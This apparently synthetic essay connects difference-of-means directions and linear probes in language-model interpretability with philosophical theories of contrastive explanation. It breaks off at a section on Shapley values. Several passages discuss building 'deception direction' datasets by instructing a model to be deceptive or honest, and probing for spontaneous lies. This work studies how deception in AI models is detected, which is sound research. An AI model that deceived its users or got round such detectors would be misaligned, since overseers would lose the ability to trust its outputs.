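# Contrastive Explanation and the Choice of Foil in Difference-of-Means Directions

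## Difference-of-means directions and contrastive questions

A difference-of-means direction is a vector that researchers compute from a language model's internal states to find how the model represents a property of text, such as sentiment, truthfulness, refusal or deception. They collect one batch of prompts that show the property and another that lack it, average the model's internal states over each batch, and subtract one average from the other. The method requires no training and works with a few hundred examples, which has made it a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers usually name the resulting direction after a single property, as in "the truth direction" or "the refusal direction".

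Many philosophers of science hold that the question "why did this happen?" often has an unspoken second half, "rather than that", and that the right answer depends on how one fills it in. When computing a difference-of-means direction, the second batch of prompts plays the role of "that".

### From prompts to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vectors using information from the surrounding text, so "bank" ends up with one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta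 with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Each activation in this model is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and nobody can tell by looking at it what information about the text it contains.

Directions in that space are easier to interpret. Much evidence suggests that models encode some human concepts approximately as straight lines, with more of the concept present the further an activation lies along the line. Braun reviews this evidence and concludes that this is true of some concepts but almost certainly not all.

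In one of Braun's examples, the researcher looks for a direction corresponding to a preference for small immediate rewards. A multiple-choice question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the researcher prepares two copies, one ending with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The model processes both, and the researcher records the layer 13 activation at each answer letter. Subtracting the patient copy's activation from the impatient copy's removes what the two have in common, including topic, wording and format. The difference reflects the choice of the impatient answer over the patient one, but it also reflects the fact that one copy ended in "B" and the other in "A", so a single pair gives a poor estimate. Averaging over many questions, with the impatient answer sometimes "A" and sometimes "B", tends to cancel this accidental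 difference. Braun uses 250 questions for each direction.

Call the impatient copies the positive set, P, and the patient copies the negative set, Q. The direction is then

d = (mean activation over P) − (mean activation over Q).

Suppose, as a toy example, that each activation consists of two numbers. Let P contain (3, 1) and (5, 1), with mean (4, 1), and let Q contain (1, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 2). Then d = (4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1). Changing which member of P is paired with which member of Q does not change d, because the average of the paired differences always equals the difference of the averages. Pairing does matter when the researcher writes the prompts, because it keeps the two sets alike in everything but the behaviour.

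*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common variants: taking the difference within a single pair, averaging the differences over many pairs, or taking the main axis of variation among the differences (their first principal component). Researchers also choose the layer and token position at which to record activations. All these methods start from a contrast between examples.

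### Reading and steering

Researchers can use d to read the model by projecting the activation from a new piece of text onto it. They multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products to get a score. In the toy case, the activation (4, 2) scores 4 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 10, while the mean of P scores 11 and the mean of Q scores 1, so the new text looks much more like P than like Q. Braun rescales such scores so that the mean of the positive set falls at +1, the mean of the negative set at −1 and the midpoint at zero. The new text scores 0.8 on this scale, which is set by the prompts that the researcher chose.

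Researchers commonly measure how well a score detects something by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two deceptive responses score 9 and 6, and two honest ones score 7 and 2. The deceptive response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all except 6 and 7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negative cases higher than positive ones. The AUROC depends on the test cases as well as the detector. Replacing the honest response that scored 7 with one that scores 1 would raise the AUROC to 1 without any change to d.

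The other use of d is steering. While the model generates text, researchers add a multiple of d to its activations at the chosen layer, or subtract it, and see whether the output changes:

new activation = old activation + λd,

where λ sets the strength. With λ = 1 in the toy case, the mean of Q, (1, 2), moves exactly onto the mean of P, (4, 1). Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove a general version of this. Suppose one wants a single vector to add to every negative activation so that it lands as near as possible to its positive partner, measured by average squared distance. The best vector is the difference of means. They draw the corollary that the best vector depends on the dataset, since a different collection of pairs has a different mean difference. In their tests on seven behaviours, among them refusal and willingness to accept correction,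 the difference of means steered multiple-choice answers more accurately than the three alternatives they tried.

However, the theorem concerns distances between activations, and a short distance does not guarantee the desired output. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered the same Llama model on 36 behaviours in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They found that steering had a positive effect on average but made the desired answer less likely for roughly a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

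Researchers measure how alike two directions are with cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Dividing by the lengths means that only the angle between the vectors matters. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, although one is three times as long. For (1, 0) and (1, 1), which lie 45 degrees apart, it is about 0.71. Perpendicular vectors such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0, and opposite ones give −1. In a space of thousands of dimensions, nearly all pairs of random directions are close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them is under 0.02 in size, so a value of 0.3 is far beyond chance, even though it would suggest only weak agreement in two dimensions.

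Braun and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare directions that were all meant to capture the same behaviour. They wrote the training prompts in seven styles, some with the answer letter filled in, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some with worked examples. Directions computed from the same questions in different styles had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they steered about equally well. This makes it doubtful that a behaviour has a single direction. Because each change of style altered both the positive and the negative prompts, the experiment doesn't show how much of the divergence came from either set.

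### Trained probes

Many experiments on deception and refusal use a probe instead of a difference of means, or alongside it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether a property is present. Probes are usually linear, which means that they score an activation by projecting it onto a direction, as a difference of means does. The two methods differ in how they obtain that direction. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), which tests whether models distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information, uses both. It computes the difference-of-means direction from the two averages alone, but trains its probes by adjusting their weights step by step to classify the training examples as well as possible.

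A trained probe therefore responds to the spread of the examples within each set, which the averages leave out. Suppose the means of P and Q differ by (1, 1), but the examples in both sets vary more along the first coordinate (a variance of 4) than along the second (a variance of 1). The difference of means weights the two coordinates equally. A classifier does better with more weight on the second coordinate, because it varies less, and if the scatter is Gaussian, the ideal weighting is (0.25, 1). This weighting comes from Fisher's linear discriminant, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix (a table of how much the coordinates vary, singly and together). Here it raises the AUROC from about 0.74 to about 0.79 and turns the direction by about 31 degrees.

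A probe that separates two classes better can point further from the direction a model uses to represent the difference between them. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which proposed the difference of means as a probe that needs no optimisation, describes a hypothetical model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not quite perpendicular to it. In this scenario, logistic regression, the most common way to train a linear probe, tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the unrelated feature, while the difference of means stays on it. In the paper's experiments, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, but the difference of means had the stronger causal connection to what the model wrote.

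In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a continuous series of directions, from a covariance-adjusted discriminant to the plain difference of means, in three models. They held constant how much each direction disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that detected the concept best was never the one that steered best, and the one that steered best was nearer the difference of means. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, however, a direction partway along the series steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the plain difference of means, though this advantage shrank or vanished when they used the same texts for detection and steering.

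Experimenters often use trained probes to detect a feature and mean differences to steer it, as Luikham (2026) does for deception in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. But both methods need negative examples. A probe learns to tell P from Q, and it can do so using any feature that reliably separates the two sets, even one the researcher did not intend.

### Fact and foil

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton uses a famine example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré to show that different people can need different explanations of the same event. An Indian peasant may explain a famine in India by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to stock food reserves. Both explanations are correct, and in Lipton's analysis they answer different questions. The peasant wants to know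 why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the drought explains that because the other years had none. The official wants to know why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries. If those countries also had a drought, the drought cannot explain the difference, but the lack of food reserves can.

Philosophers call the event to be explained, here this year's famine in India, the fact (Lipton's paper uses "effect"). They call the case it is compared with, here the other years or the other countries, the foil. The explanandum is everything one is asked to explain. On a contrastive reading it includes the foil, so "famine this year rather than last year" and "famine here rather than there" are two explananda that share a fact. Philosophers dispute exactly what a cause must do to explain such a contrast, but the famine example shows that changing the foil while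 keeping the fact fixed can require a new answer.

Experimental contrasts also have a foil. In the study of rhetorical questions, the foil is the negative set, which consists of questions that ask for information. If the negative set had consisted of plain statements, part of the resulting direction might have reflected the difference between asking and asserting.

The foil is easier to overlook with deception. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one widely used design. The experimenters take 306 true statements, present each as the assistant's words, and cut the last five words so that the statement could still end truthfully or falsely. They precede each with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, which describes the assistant as honest in one copy and deceptive in the other. They exclude the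 system prompt's activations because its wording would reveal which copy is which. The statements are identical across the two sets, so the contrast is between a model told to deceive and a model told to be honest, partway through the same true statement.

Other researchers compare lies that a model tells unprompted with honest answers in similar circumstances. Luikham found that directions from the two kinds of comparison agree only in part, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. One could also contrast deception with an innocent mistake, a refusal to answer, or a false sentence spoken by a fictional character. Each choice supplies a Q to subtract, and researchers could publish any of the resulting differences as "the deception direction" without specifying what deception was contrasted with.

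## Philosophical accounts of "why P rather than Q"

A drought can explain a famine relative to one foil but not another. Philosophers mostly agree on judgments like this one, but they have had trouble finding a rule that yields them all. They have proposed several rules since about 1980 and have used two cases for much of the testing.

In one example, Smith has contracted paresis and Jones has not. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that affects the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, and only a small percentage of them do. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones contracted paresis if Jones did not have syphilis, but not if both men had it.

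The other case is from the life of the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in Australia in 1979. He asked why he had gone there rather than to Oxford. If only Monash invited him, the invitation explains why. If Oxford invited him too, the Monash invitation is still among the causes of his going to Monash, but it doesn't explain why he went there rather than to Oxford.

### Contrast classes and limited negations

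Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known formulation of the contrastive idea in 1980. He analyzed a why-question into a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. The topic is the proposition to be explained, which the questioner takes to be true. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, and the questioner takes all the others to be false. The relevance relation determines what kind of consideration counts as an answer. For example, someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear about the pumping of the heart or about the body's need for oxygen, and the topic and contrast class alone don't determine which.

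Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, illustrates the contrast class with van Fraassen's example "Why did Adam eat the apple?", a sentence that can be used to ask different questions. If the question is why Adam rather than someone else ate it, the answer might be that the other person dislikes apples. If it is why he ate the apple rather than doing something else with it, the answer might be that apples are not much use for anything else. If it is why he ate an apple rather than some other food, perhaps there was no other food.

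Van Fraassen's account analyses what someone is asking, but does less to determine which answers are correct. If the topic is "Smith contracted paresis" and the contrast class includes "Jones contracted paresis", any doctor would count Smith's syphilis as relevant, whether or not Jones had syphilis too. Van Fraassen adds that a good answer favours the topic over its rivals, but learning that Smith had syphilis raises the chance of his paresis relative to Jones's even if Jones was also infected. The account can therefore count Smith's syphilis as a good answer even when it doesn't distinguish him from Jones. The same problem arises with the invitation from Monash when Oxford has sent one too. Getting the right verdicts would require building the comparison with the foil into the relevance relation, which van Fraassen leaves to the context.

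Alan Garfinkel, writing a year later, focused more on how a foil changes a question. In *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, Ylikoski (2001) retells Garfinkel's best-known example, in which a prison priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks and Sutton replies, "Well, that's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than grocery stores.

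Garfinkel called the foil a "limited negation". The plain negation of "Lewis went to Monash" covers every way he might have failed to go, including staying at home, falling ill and going to any other university. "Lewis went to Oxford" covers only one of these. The term fits this case well, but not the case of Smith and Jones, because Jones's getting paresis is not a way for Smith to avoid it. Both men could have got it. To make the foil a limited negation of Smith's paresis, one has to restate it as something about Smith.

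### Exclusion and the counterfactual test

Lipton shows that explaining P and noting that P ruled out Q is not always enough to explain why P rather than Q. He calls this approach the exclusion model and compares it with a 1988 paper by Dennis Temple. The model fails in both cases. Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting paresis too, so the model cannot explain why Smith rather than Jones contracted it. In the Monash case, the model accepts too many explanations. Being at Monash ruled out being at Oxford, so anything that explains why Lewis went to Monash would also explain why he went there rather than to Oxford, whether or not Oxford had invited him. It would equally explain why he went there rather than anywhere else. The model therefore cannot account for how a change of foil can turn a good explanation into a bad one.

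Lewis made a better proposal in *Causal Explanation*. He holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and that plain and contrastive why-questions are two kinds of request for such information. An answer to the contrastive kind must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. To explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, Lewis can cite the invitation from Monash, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. He can't cite his wish to be among good friends, though it was one of his reasons for going to Monash, because he had good friends in Oxford too and the wish would also have been a cause of his going there.

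Under this test, whether a cause explains an outcome can also depend on the foil. In one of Lipton's examples, Johnson wins a race held at high altitude. If Johnson runs well in thin air and Christie does not, the altitude explains why Johnson rather than Christie won, since it would not have helped Christie to win. It does not explain why Johnson beat Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist.

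Lewis's test fails when the foil has a cause of its own. Suppose that Smith and Jones both had syphilis. Smith's syphilis caused his paresis and would not have caused Jones's, because one man's infection does not give another man paresis. Smith's syphilis therefore passes the test, but it does not explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. Similarly, if both universities had sent invitations, the letter from Monash would still pass, because it would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. Lipton argues that the test is too easy when the foil is compatible with the fact, because few causes of one event would have been causes of a separate one.

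Applying the test to kinds of cause instead of particular causes does not fix it. The revised test requires that nothing of the same kind as the cited cause would have caused Q. This correctly excludes the Monash invitation when both universities invited Lewis, since an invitation would have been among the causes of his going to Oxford. But Lipton points out that it also excludes the invitation when only Monash sent one, even though the invitation is then a good explanation. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, any trip to Oxford would have had an invitation among its causes.

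### The difference condition

Lipton's own account starts from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a nineteenth-century description of the controlled experiment. Mill compares a case where an effect occurs with a case where it does not. If the two cases share every possible cause except one, which is present only where the effect occurs, the investigator may infer that it is a cause of the effect. For example, a doctor who does not know what causes paresis may find that the only relevant difference between the two men's medical histories is Smith's syphilis. The doctor may then conclude that syphilis causes paresis.

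Mill reasons from effects to causes, whereas someone who gives an explanation already knows the cause. But both compare a case where the effect occurs with one where it doesn't, and look for an earlier difference. Lipton turns this into the difference condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding cause in the history of the case where Q failed to occur. Lewis considers what would have happened if he had gone to Oxford, whereas Lipton considers what did happen, such as whether Oxford invited Lewis and whether Jones had syphilis.

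The table compares the accounts on the four versions of the two cases. In the paresis rows, the entries for kinds of cause follow from the medical assumption that only people with syphilis get paresis.

| Situation and cited cause | Does the cause explain the contrast? | Exclusion model | Counterfactual test, particular cause | Counterfactual test, kind of cause | Difference condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
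| Only Smith had syphilis; cite his syphilis | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both had syphilis; cite Smith's | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Only Monash invited; cite its invitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both invited; cite Monash's invitation | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only the difference condition gives the ordinary verdict in every row. But Lipton calls it "clearly too simple as it stands" and lists several questions he cannot answer.

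One question is what makes a cause in one history correspond to a cause in another. The lack of an invitation from Oxford helps explain why Lewis went to Monash rather than to Oxford, but the lack of one from Cambridge does not. Ylikoski explains that the missing item is meant to be related to Q as the cited cause is related to P. People usually see at once which item this is, but Lipton admits that he has no principled analysis of how they do it.

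A related question is how broadly to describe the cause. Suppose both universities invited Lewis. If one describes the cause as "an invitation", Oxford's letter corresponds to it and the explanation fails, as it should. But if one describes it as "an invitation with an Australian stamp", nothing from Oxford corresponds to it, so a bad explanation satisfies the difference condition. The condition needs a restriction on how causes may be described, but does not contain one.

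In other cases, the foil is only a possibility that did not come about. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, and a particle swerved rather than continuing in a straight line because it passed through a field. The cause clearly made the difference in both cases, but there is no second thermometer or particle to compare. The condition is easy to apply when there are two actual instances, but Lipton leaves open how to extend it to cases like these. He also leaves open whether the absence of a corresponding cause is enough, or whether that cause must be one that would have helped to bring about the foil.

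The last question on his list arises in almost every real comparison, because two histories seldom differ in only one cause. Suppose that Monash invited Lewis and offered him a good salary, while Oxford did neither. Both differences favour Monash, and the condition does not determine whether an explanation has to cite the invitation, the salary or both. Or suppose that Oxford offered the better salary but sent no invitation, so that the differences favour opposite sides. An explanation of the contrast would presumably have to show why the invitation outweighed the salary, and citing a cause that is present on one side and absent on the other does not show that.

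Ylikoski notes that Mill's method has the same weakness, since an experimenter who finds several differences cannot tell which one matters from the comparison alone. Lipton suggested elsewhere that one can shorten the list by preferring causes that tell the questioner something new, that were sufficient for the effect, or that were necessary for it in the circumstances. Ylikoski does not object to these preferences but thinks they are incomplete. On his account, an explanation must cite something in the causal process that led to P, and there must also be a mechanism that ensures that P occurs rather than Q because of the cited cause. He thinks other writers overlooked the mechanism because it is already familiar in their examples, such as an invitation bringing about a visit.

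Ylikoski applies this to an old puzzle about George, who sets out across a desert. One enemy has poisoned the water in his can, and another, unaware of this, has made a hole in it. The water leaks out before George drinks any, and he dies of thirst. The hole alone explains why he died of thirst. To explain why he died on the journey at all, Ylikoski argues, one must cite both the hole and the poison, because without the hole the poison would have killed him. But the poison didn't kill him, so one must also describe the mechanism to show how the two causes were related.

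### Compatible foils and the counterfactual behind them

In questions of the form "why P rather than Q", P and Q are often incompatible, as with going to Monash and going to Oxford in the same months. But people also ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, knowing that both could have. Compatible foils like this one refute the exclusion model. Lipton asks why "rather than" still hints at incompatibility in such questions, and answers that the actual foil is a surrogate for a claim about what might have been.

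He suggests that the ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself, in this case Smith as he is with Smith in a world where he stayed healthy. Nobody can observe both, so we compare Smith with the most similar person we can find, here Jones. Asking about Jones is a way of asking what would have been different if Smith had not had paresis. Smith's having paresis and his not having it do exclude each other.

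If we are interested only in Smith, one may wonder why anyone mentions Jones. Lipton's answer depends on the kind of counterfactual that explanation requires. Most counterfactuals run forwards in time, such as "if Johnson had never trained, he would not have won." Explanation requires one that runs backwards, such as "if Johnson had not won, what would have been different earlier?" This is very hard to answer, because he might have trained less, he might have fallen, or another runner might have been faster.

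A foil makes the question more definite in two ways, which Lipton calls focusing and fixing. It focuses the question by replacing "if Johnson had not won" with something narrower, such as "if Johnson had lost to Christie", which applies Garfinkel's idea of limited negation.

The foil determines which parts of the past are held fixed. When Jones is the foil for Smith, everything in Smith's history that has a counterpart in Jones's history stays as it is. Lipton therefore asks how Smith's past would have been different if he had not had paresis, keeping it the same wherever it resembles Jones's. If Jones never had syphilis, the answer can be that Smith would not have had it either. If Jones had it, Smith's syphilis is held fixed, and the answer has to lie elsewhere. Since nobody knows why only some people with untreated syphilis get paresis, that answer may not be available, even though the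 question is easy when Jones is uninfected. Similarly, if Oxford also sent an invitation, the Monash invitation is held fixed and no longer explains the choice.

The answer to a contrastive question leaves out every similarity between the two cases, including those nobody has noticed, so the questioner does not need to list them. Lipton regards this as one of the neat features of the technique, because it lets people hold more of the past constant than they know about.

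Lipton's argument depends on the claim that the past would have been different if the present had been, which Lewis denied. On what Lewis called the standard way of settling such counterfactuals, the past would have been the same, with a small violation of the actual laws of nature to allow for the change. Lipton finds this incredible and adds that it undermines Lewis's own test. To judge that a wish for company would have been a cause of Lewis's going to Oxford, we have to imagine him writing different letters, talking to different people and booking different tickets. If everything up to the last minute would have been just as it was before the trip to Monash, we cannot tell which causes would have led him to Oxford.

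Contrastive explanations also require less than complete ones. The deductive-nomological model, made influential by the philosopher Carl Hempel, requires an explainer to deduce the event from laws of nature and prior conditions. Lipton observes that few people could do that for Lewis's trip to Monash. A contrastive explanation gives what he calls "sufficiency on the cheap", meaning that the cited cause is enough to make the difference, given everything the comparison holds constant. A contrastive explanation can also be more useful. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete list of the causes will include many that a working engine also needs, and removing one of those may stop the car from running. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally points to what needs repair.

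### Two people or two possibilities

Lipton treats Smith and Jones as a genuine pair of fact and foil, although he thinks the foil stands in for something else. Ylikoski objects that if the comparison with Jones is only a stand-in, the real foil was always about Smith. On his view, the proper question is why Smith has paresis rather than being like Jones, who doesn't, and all apparently compatible foils become incompatible when restated this way. He accepts that people can sensibly say "Smith rather than Jones", but his claim is about which questions an explanation can answer.

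Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, distinguishes more sharply between two uses of "rather than". Sometimes it introduces a contrast class, a set of alternatives for a single case, such as Adam eating the apple or throwing it away. At other times it compares two cases, such as Smith and Jones, which Gijsbers calls a contrast of parallels. Both men face the same alternatives, getting paresis or not, but a different one came true for each. The same generalisation, linking paresis to untreated syphilis, applies to both.

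We can explain why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away by applying a generalisation about hungry people once. To explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, we must apply the generalisation about syphilis twice, to show why Smith got the disease and why Jones did not. On this analysis, the question about Smith and Jones consists of two questions, each with its own contrast class. Gijsbers adds that some comparisons of two people need only one application. If only one of them could win an essay prize, we can explain why Jane rather than Frank won it by applying "whoever writes the best essay wins" once, to the fact that Jane's essay was better than Frank's.

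Gijsbers sees a complication in the paresis case. Most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, so one may doubt that Smith's syphilis explains his paresis, even if one is sure that it explains why he got it rather than the uninfected Jones. The contrast between the two men would then be easier to explain than Smith's paresis alone. Gijsbers does not share this doubt, but he would accommodate it by requiring a good answer to explain one half of the contrast and leave open the possibility of explaining the other. Jones's lack of infection fully explains why he did not get paresis, and Smith's infection leaves room for an explanation of his paresis that researchers have not yet found.

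The distinction bears on Lipton's idea of a surrogate. Comparing two people supports a claim about what would have happened to one of them only to the extent that the other is a good surrogate. Jones may have escaped paresis for a reason that would not have protected Smith. When the alternatives concern one person, we avoid the risk of a poor surrogate but have no second case to observe.

### How much fact and foil must share

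Some pairs make no sense as fact and foil, as in Elliott Sober's question of why the composer Kodály was a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian. Philosophers have tried to say what such pairs lack, mostly by requiring fact and foil to have something in common. Ylikoski reviews these attempts.

Garfinkel required the fact and its foils to share a presupposition, a proposition that follows from each of them. Temple objected that any P and Q meet this condition, because "P or Q" follows from each. For example, "Kodály was Hungarian" and "Kodály was a vegetarian" share the presupposition that he was one or the other.

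Sober proposed that the fact and the absence of the foil should trace back to a common cause that makes the fact more probable than the foil. Eric Barnes replied in 1994 that some pairs of fact and foil meet this requirement and still do not contrast. Ylikoski illustrates the objection with Tarja Halonen, who won Finland's presidential election on 6 February 2000 and was not depressed shortly afterwards. The two outcomes may well share a cause that made her victory more likely than depression, yet it is odd to ask why she won rather than being depressed.

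Lipton requires the history of the fact and the history of the absent foil to be largely similar. The choice of foil determines what the two histories share, and any difference between them remains a possible explanation. If Jones is Smith's neighbour, of the same age and habits, few differences remain. A medieval monk's freedom from syphilis would be only one of thousands of differences between him and Smith, and the comparison would give little help in choosing among them. The requirement therefore limits the problem of several differences but does not solve it.

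Barnes thought similarity too vague to do this alone, because it leaves open how similar the histories must be and in which respects. Halonen's victory and her freedom from depression share much of their history, since both belong to the same weeks of her life. He therefore added that the fact and the absence of the foil must be the culminating outcomes of the same type of natural causal process. An election and a psychological reaction are different types of process. Ylikoski thinks the addition is true but not much of an improvement, because we now have to ask how similar two processes must be to belong to the same type. Barnes's examples range from elections and deliberation to the perception of an apple, and Ylikoski finds it hard to see what wouldn't count as a type.

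Khalifa, by contrast, gives causes no special role. He models explanation on the accounts people give when others reproach them. A flatmate who has left the dishes dirty may have to explain why he left them rather than washing them. Washing them is the foil, something he could and should have done. In science, Khalifa argues, a foil is something one could reasonably have expected in the circumstances in which one came to accept the fact. Copernicus held that the Earth moves. His critics replied that the stars should then show parallax, a shift in their apparent positions, but did not. Copernicus had to explain why the stars looked fixed rather than shifting, and he did so by supposing they were much further away than anyone had thought.

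On Khalifa's account, Copernicus's critics could use parallax as a foil without believing that the Earth moves, because a reasonable astronomer of the time might have believed it and would then have expected parallax. The account rules out pairs such as "2 + 2 = 4 rather than London is in Asia", because no reasonable theory would lead anyone to swap one for the other. It allows the contrast between Smith and Jones, whose illnesses are compatible. It is good at explaining why some contrasts seem to need an explanation and others do not. However, a foil may be reasonable to expect and still differ from the fact in many ways, so Khalifa's condition cannot replace Lipton's requirement of similar histories when the aim is to identify a cause.

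### Contrastivism and its critics

Contrastivism is the view that all explananda, not just many of them, have the form "P rather than Q", even if nobody has mentioned Q. Van Fraassen and Garfinkel held this view, and Khalifa describes himself as "a card-carrying explanatory contrastivist". Lipton said he was agnostic about it.

The usual argument for contrastivism is that plain why-questions are ambiguous. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a sample of copper that burned green. Someone who asks why may want to know why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned green rather than not burning, or why this sample burned and others did not. No single answer satisfies all three requests. Contrastivists infer that "Why did the copper burn green?" has no satisfactory answer until somebody supplies a foil, and that a seemingly plain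 explanandum is a contrastive one whose foil has been left unstated.

Temple objected that people are often puzzled about something without having a particular alternative in mind. Ylikoski accepts this and instead treats contrastivism as a thesis about what an explanation can explain, whatever the questioner was thinking. Once someone offers an explanation, one can work out which contrasts it accounts for. Ylikoski claims that all explananda can be analysed contrastively, and that doing so is usually fruitful, but he doesn't claim that they are all contrastive by nature.

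Temple's main argument was that explaining why P rather than Q is the same as explaining why P and not Q, and John Carroll later defended a similar view. If they are right, a contrast is just a conjunction of two facts, and theories of explanation don't need foils. But where P and Q exclude each other, P entails not-Q, so "P and not Q" is logically equivalent to P. An incompatible foil would then never change the explanandum, which is the fault Lipton found in the exclusion model. Ylikoski reports another objection from David-Hillel Ruben. A person may be able to explain why snow is white and why grass is not red without having explained why snow is white rather than grass being red. The contrast requires a relation between the two facts that conjunction does not provide.

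Lipton's best argument against the conjunctive view is that a contrast can be easier to explain than the plain fact it contains. In his paresis case, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones contracted paresis, but not why he contracted it at all, since most people with syphilis never do. This example relies on the disputed assumption that a cause cannot explain an effect that it leaves improbable. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, recalls that Hempel accepted this limit for probabilities below one half, while Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey rejected it. On Salmon and Jeffrey's view, the syphilis can explain Smith's paresis.

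Another of Lipton's examples avoids the issue of probability. He went to see the play *Jumpers* one evening when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out at all. Carroll replied that the preference does explain why Lipton went. Gijsbers finds this hard to believe, since a preference only ranks the options. A man who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more also prefers contemporary plays, and nobody would think that this explains why he went to the theatre. Gijsbers concludes that someone answering a contrastive question may assume that one of the two alternatives happened. Someone answering the plain question may not, and the conjunctive view cannot account for this difference.

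Lipton also claimed that a contrast is sometimes harder to explain than the plain fact, but Gijsbers disagrees. Suppose Kate won an essay prize and her rival Frank also wrote a good essay. Lipton thought that the quality of Kate's essay explains why she won but not why she beat Frank. Gijsbers replies that it explains neither. If there were other good essays in the competition, "she wrote a good essay" does not explain why Kate won, and anyone may object that Frank wrote one too.

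The most serious objection to contrastivism, from Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick, is that some why-questions have no foil. In Markwick's example, one might want to know why the copper burned with exactly that colour without wondering why it was green rather than red. The contrastivist can reply that the question does have a foil, the flame's not being green. Gijsbers defended this reply in 2011, arguing that "Why P?" can always be read as "Why P rather than not P?" and that reading it this way is worthwhile because it gives us a single theory of all explanations. In a later article, according to Shan, he called the move unjustified except as a way to save contrastivism. The later judgement seems right. The contrast lets us assume only that either P or not P is true, which is a logical truth, so adding the foil doesn't narrow the question.

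Michael Strevens has a more technical objection to the same move, which Shan summarises. If "Why P?" means "Why P rather than not P?", then an answer must also explain why not-P failed to occur, which an ordinary explanation of P does not need to do. In this form the argument is weaker than Markwick's, because "not-P failed to occur" just means that P occurred, so it is not obvious that there is anything further to explain.

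In his later article, Gijsbers tries to end the dispute. He proposes that the explanation of a plain fact is the full explanation, which covers every difference between the fact and all its alternatives, and that a contrastive explanation is the part of it that the foil determines. Ylikoski had already defined a complete explanation in nearly the same way, as one that explains a fact against all possible foils, and had remarked that this would mean describing the fact's whole causal history. On Gijsbers's proposal, Markwick can keep his plain explanandum, and the contrastivist can still insist that nobody ever explains it in full. Gijsbers thinks they then disagree only about how to use the word "explanation".

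Shan doubts that this saves the distinction, because if nobody can give a full explanation, there are no actual non-contrastive explanations. Everyday explanations may also involve more than one contrast. Gijsbers imagines a man who sees a colleague fall past his office window. A full explanation of why the colleague fell rather than stayed inside would have to cover the colleague's state of mind, his distrust of doctors and much else, so nobody could finish it. An answer that someone could finish would need a second contrast on the side of the cause, such as the colleague's distrust of doctors rather than some other attitude to them. Shan suggests that philosophers may need a theory of the relativity of explanation that doesn't use contrasts. Such a theory would still have to preserve the point on which Gijsbers and the contrastivists agree, that someone who knows why the copper burned green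 rather than yellow may not know why it caught fire.

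## How explainable AI made the reference part of the question

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models intelligible, encountered the problem of the unstated foil in the late 2010s. Many of their models used a short list of facts about a person to predict something, such as whether a loan applicant would repay. When an applicant asked why the model had turned her down, the answer was often a feature attribution, a list of numbers that divides the credit or blame for one prediction among the model's inputs. To calculate these numbers, researchers must decide what it means for an input to be absent, usually by comparing the applicant with somebody else.

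### Shapley values and a rejected loan

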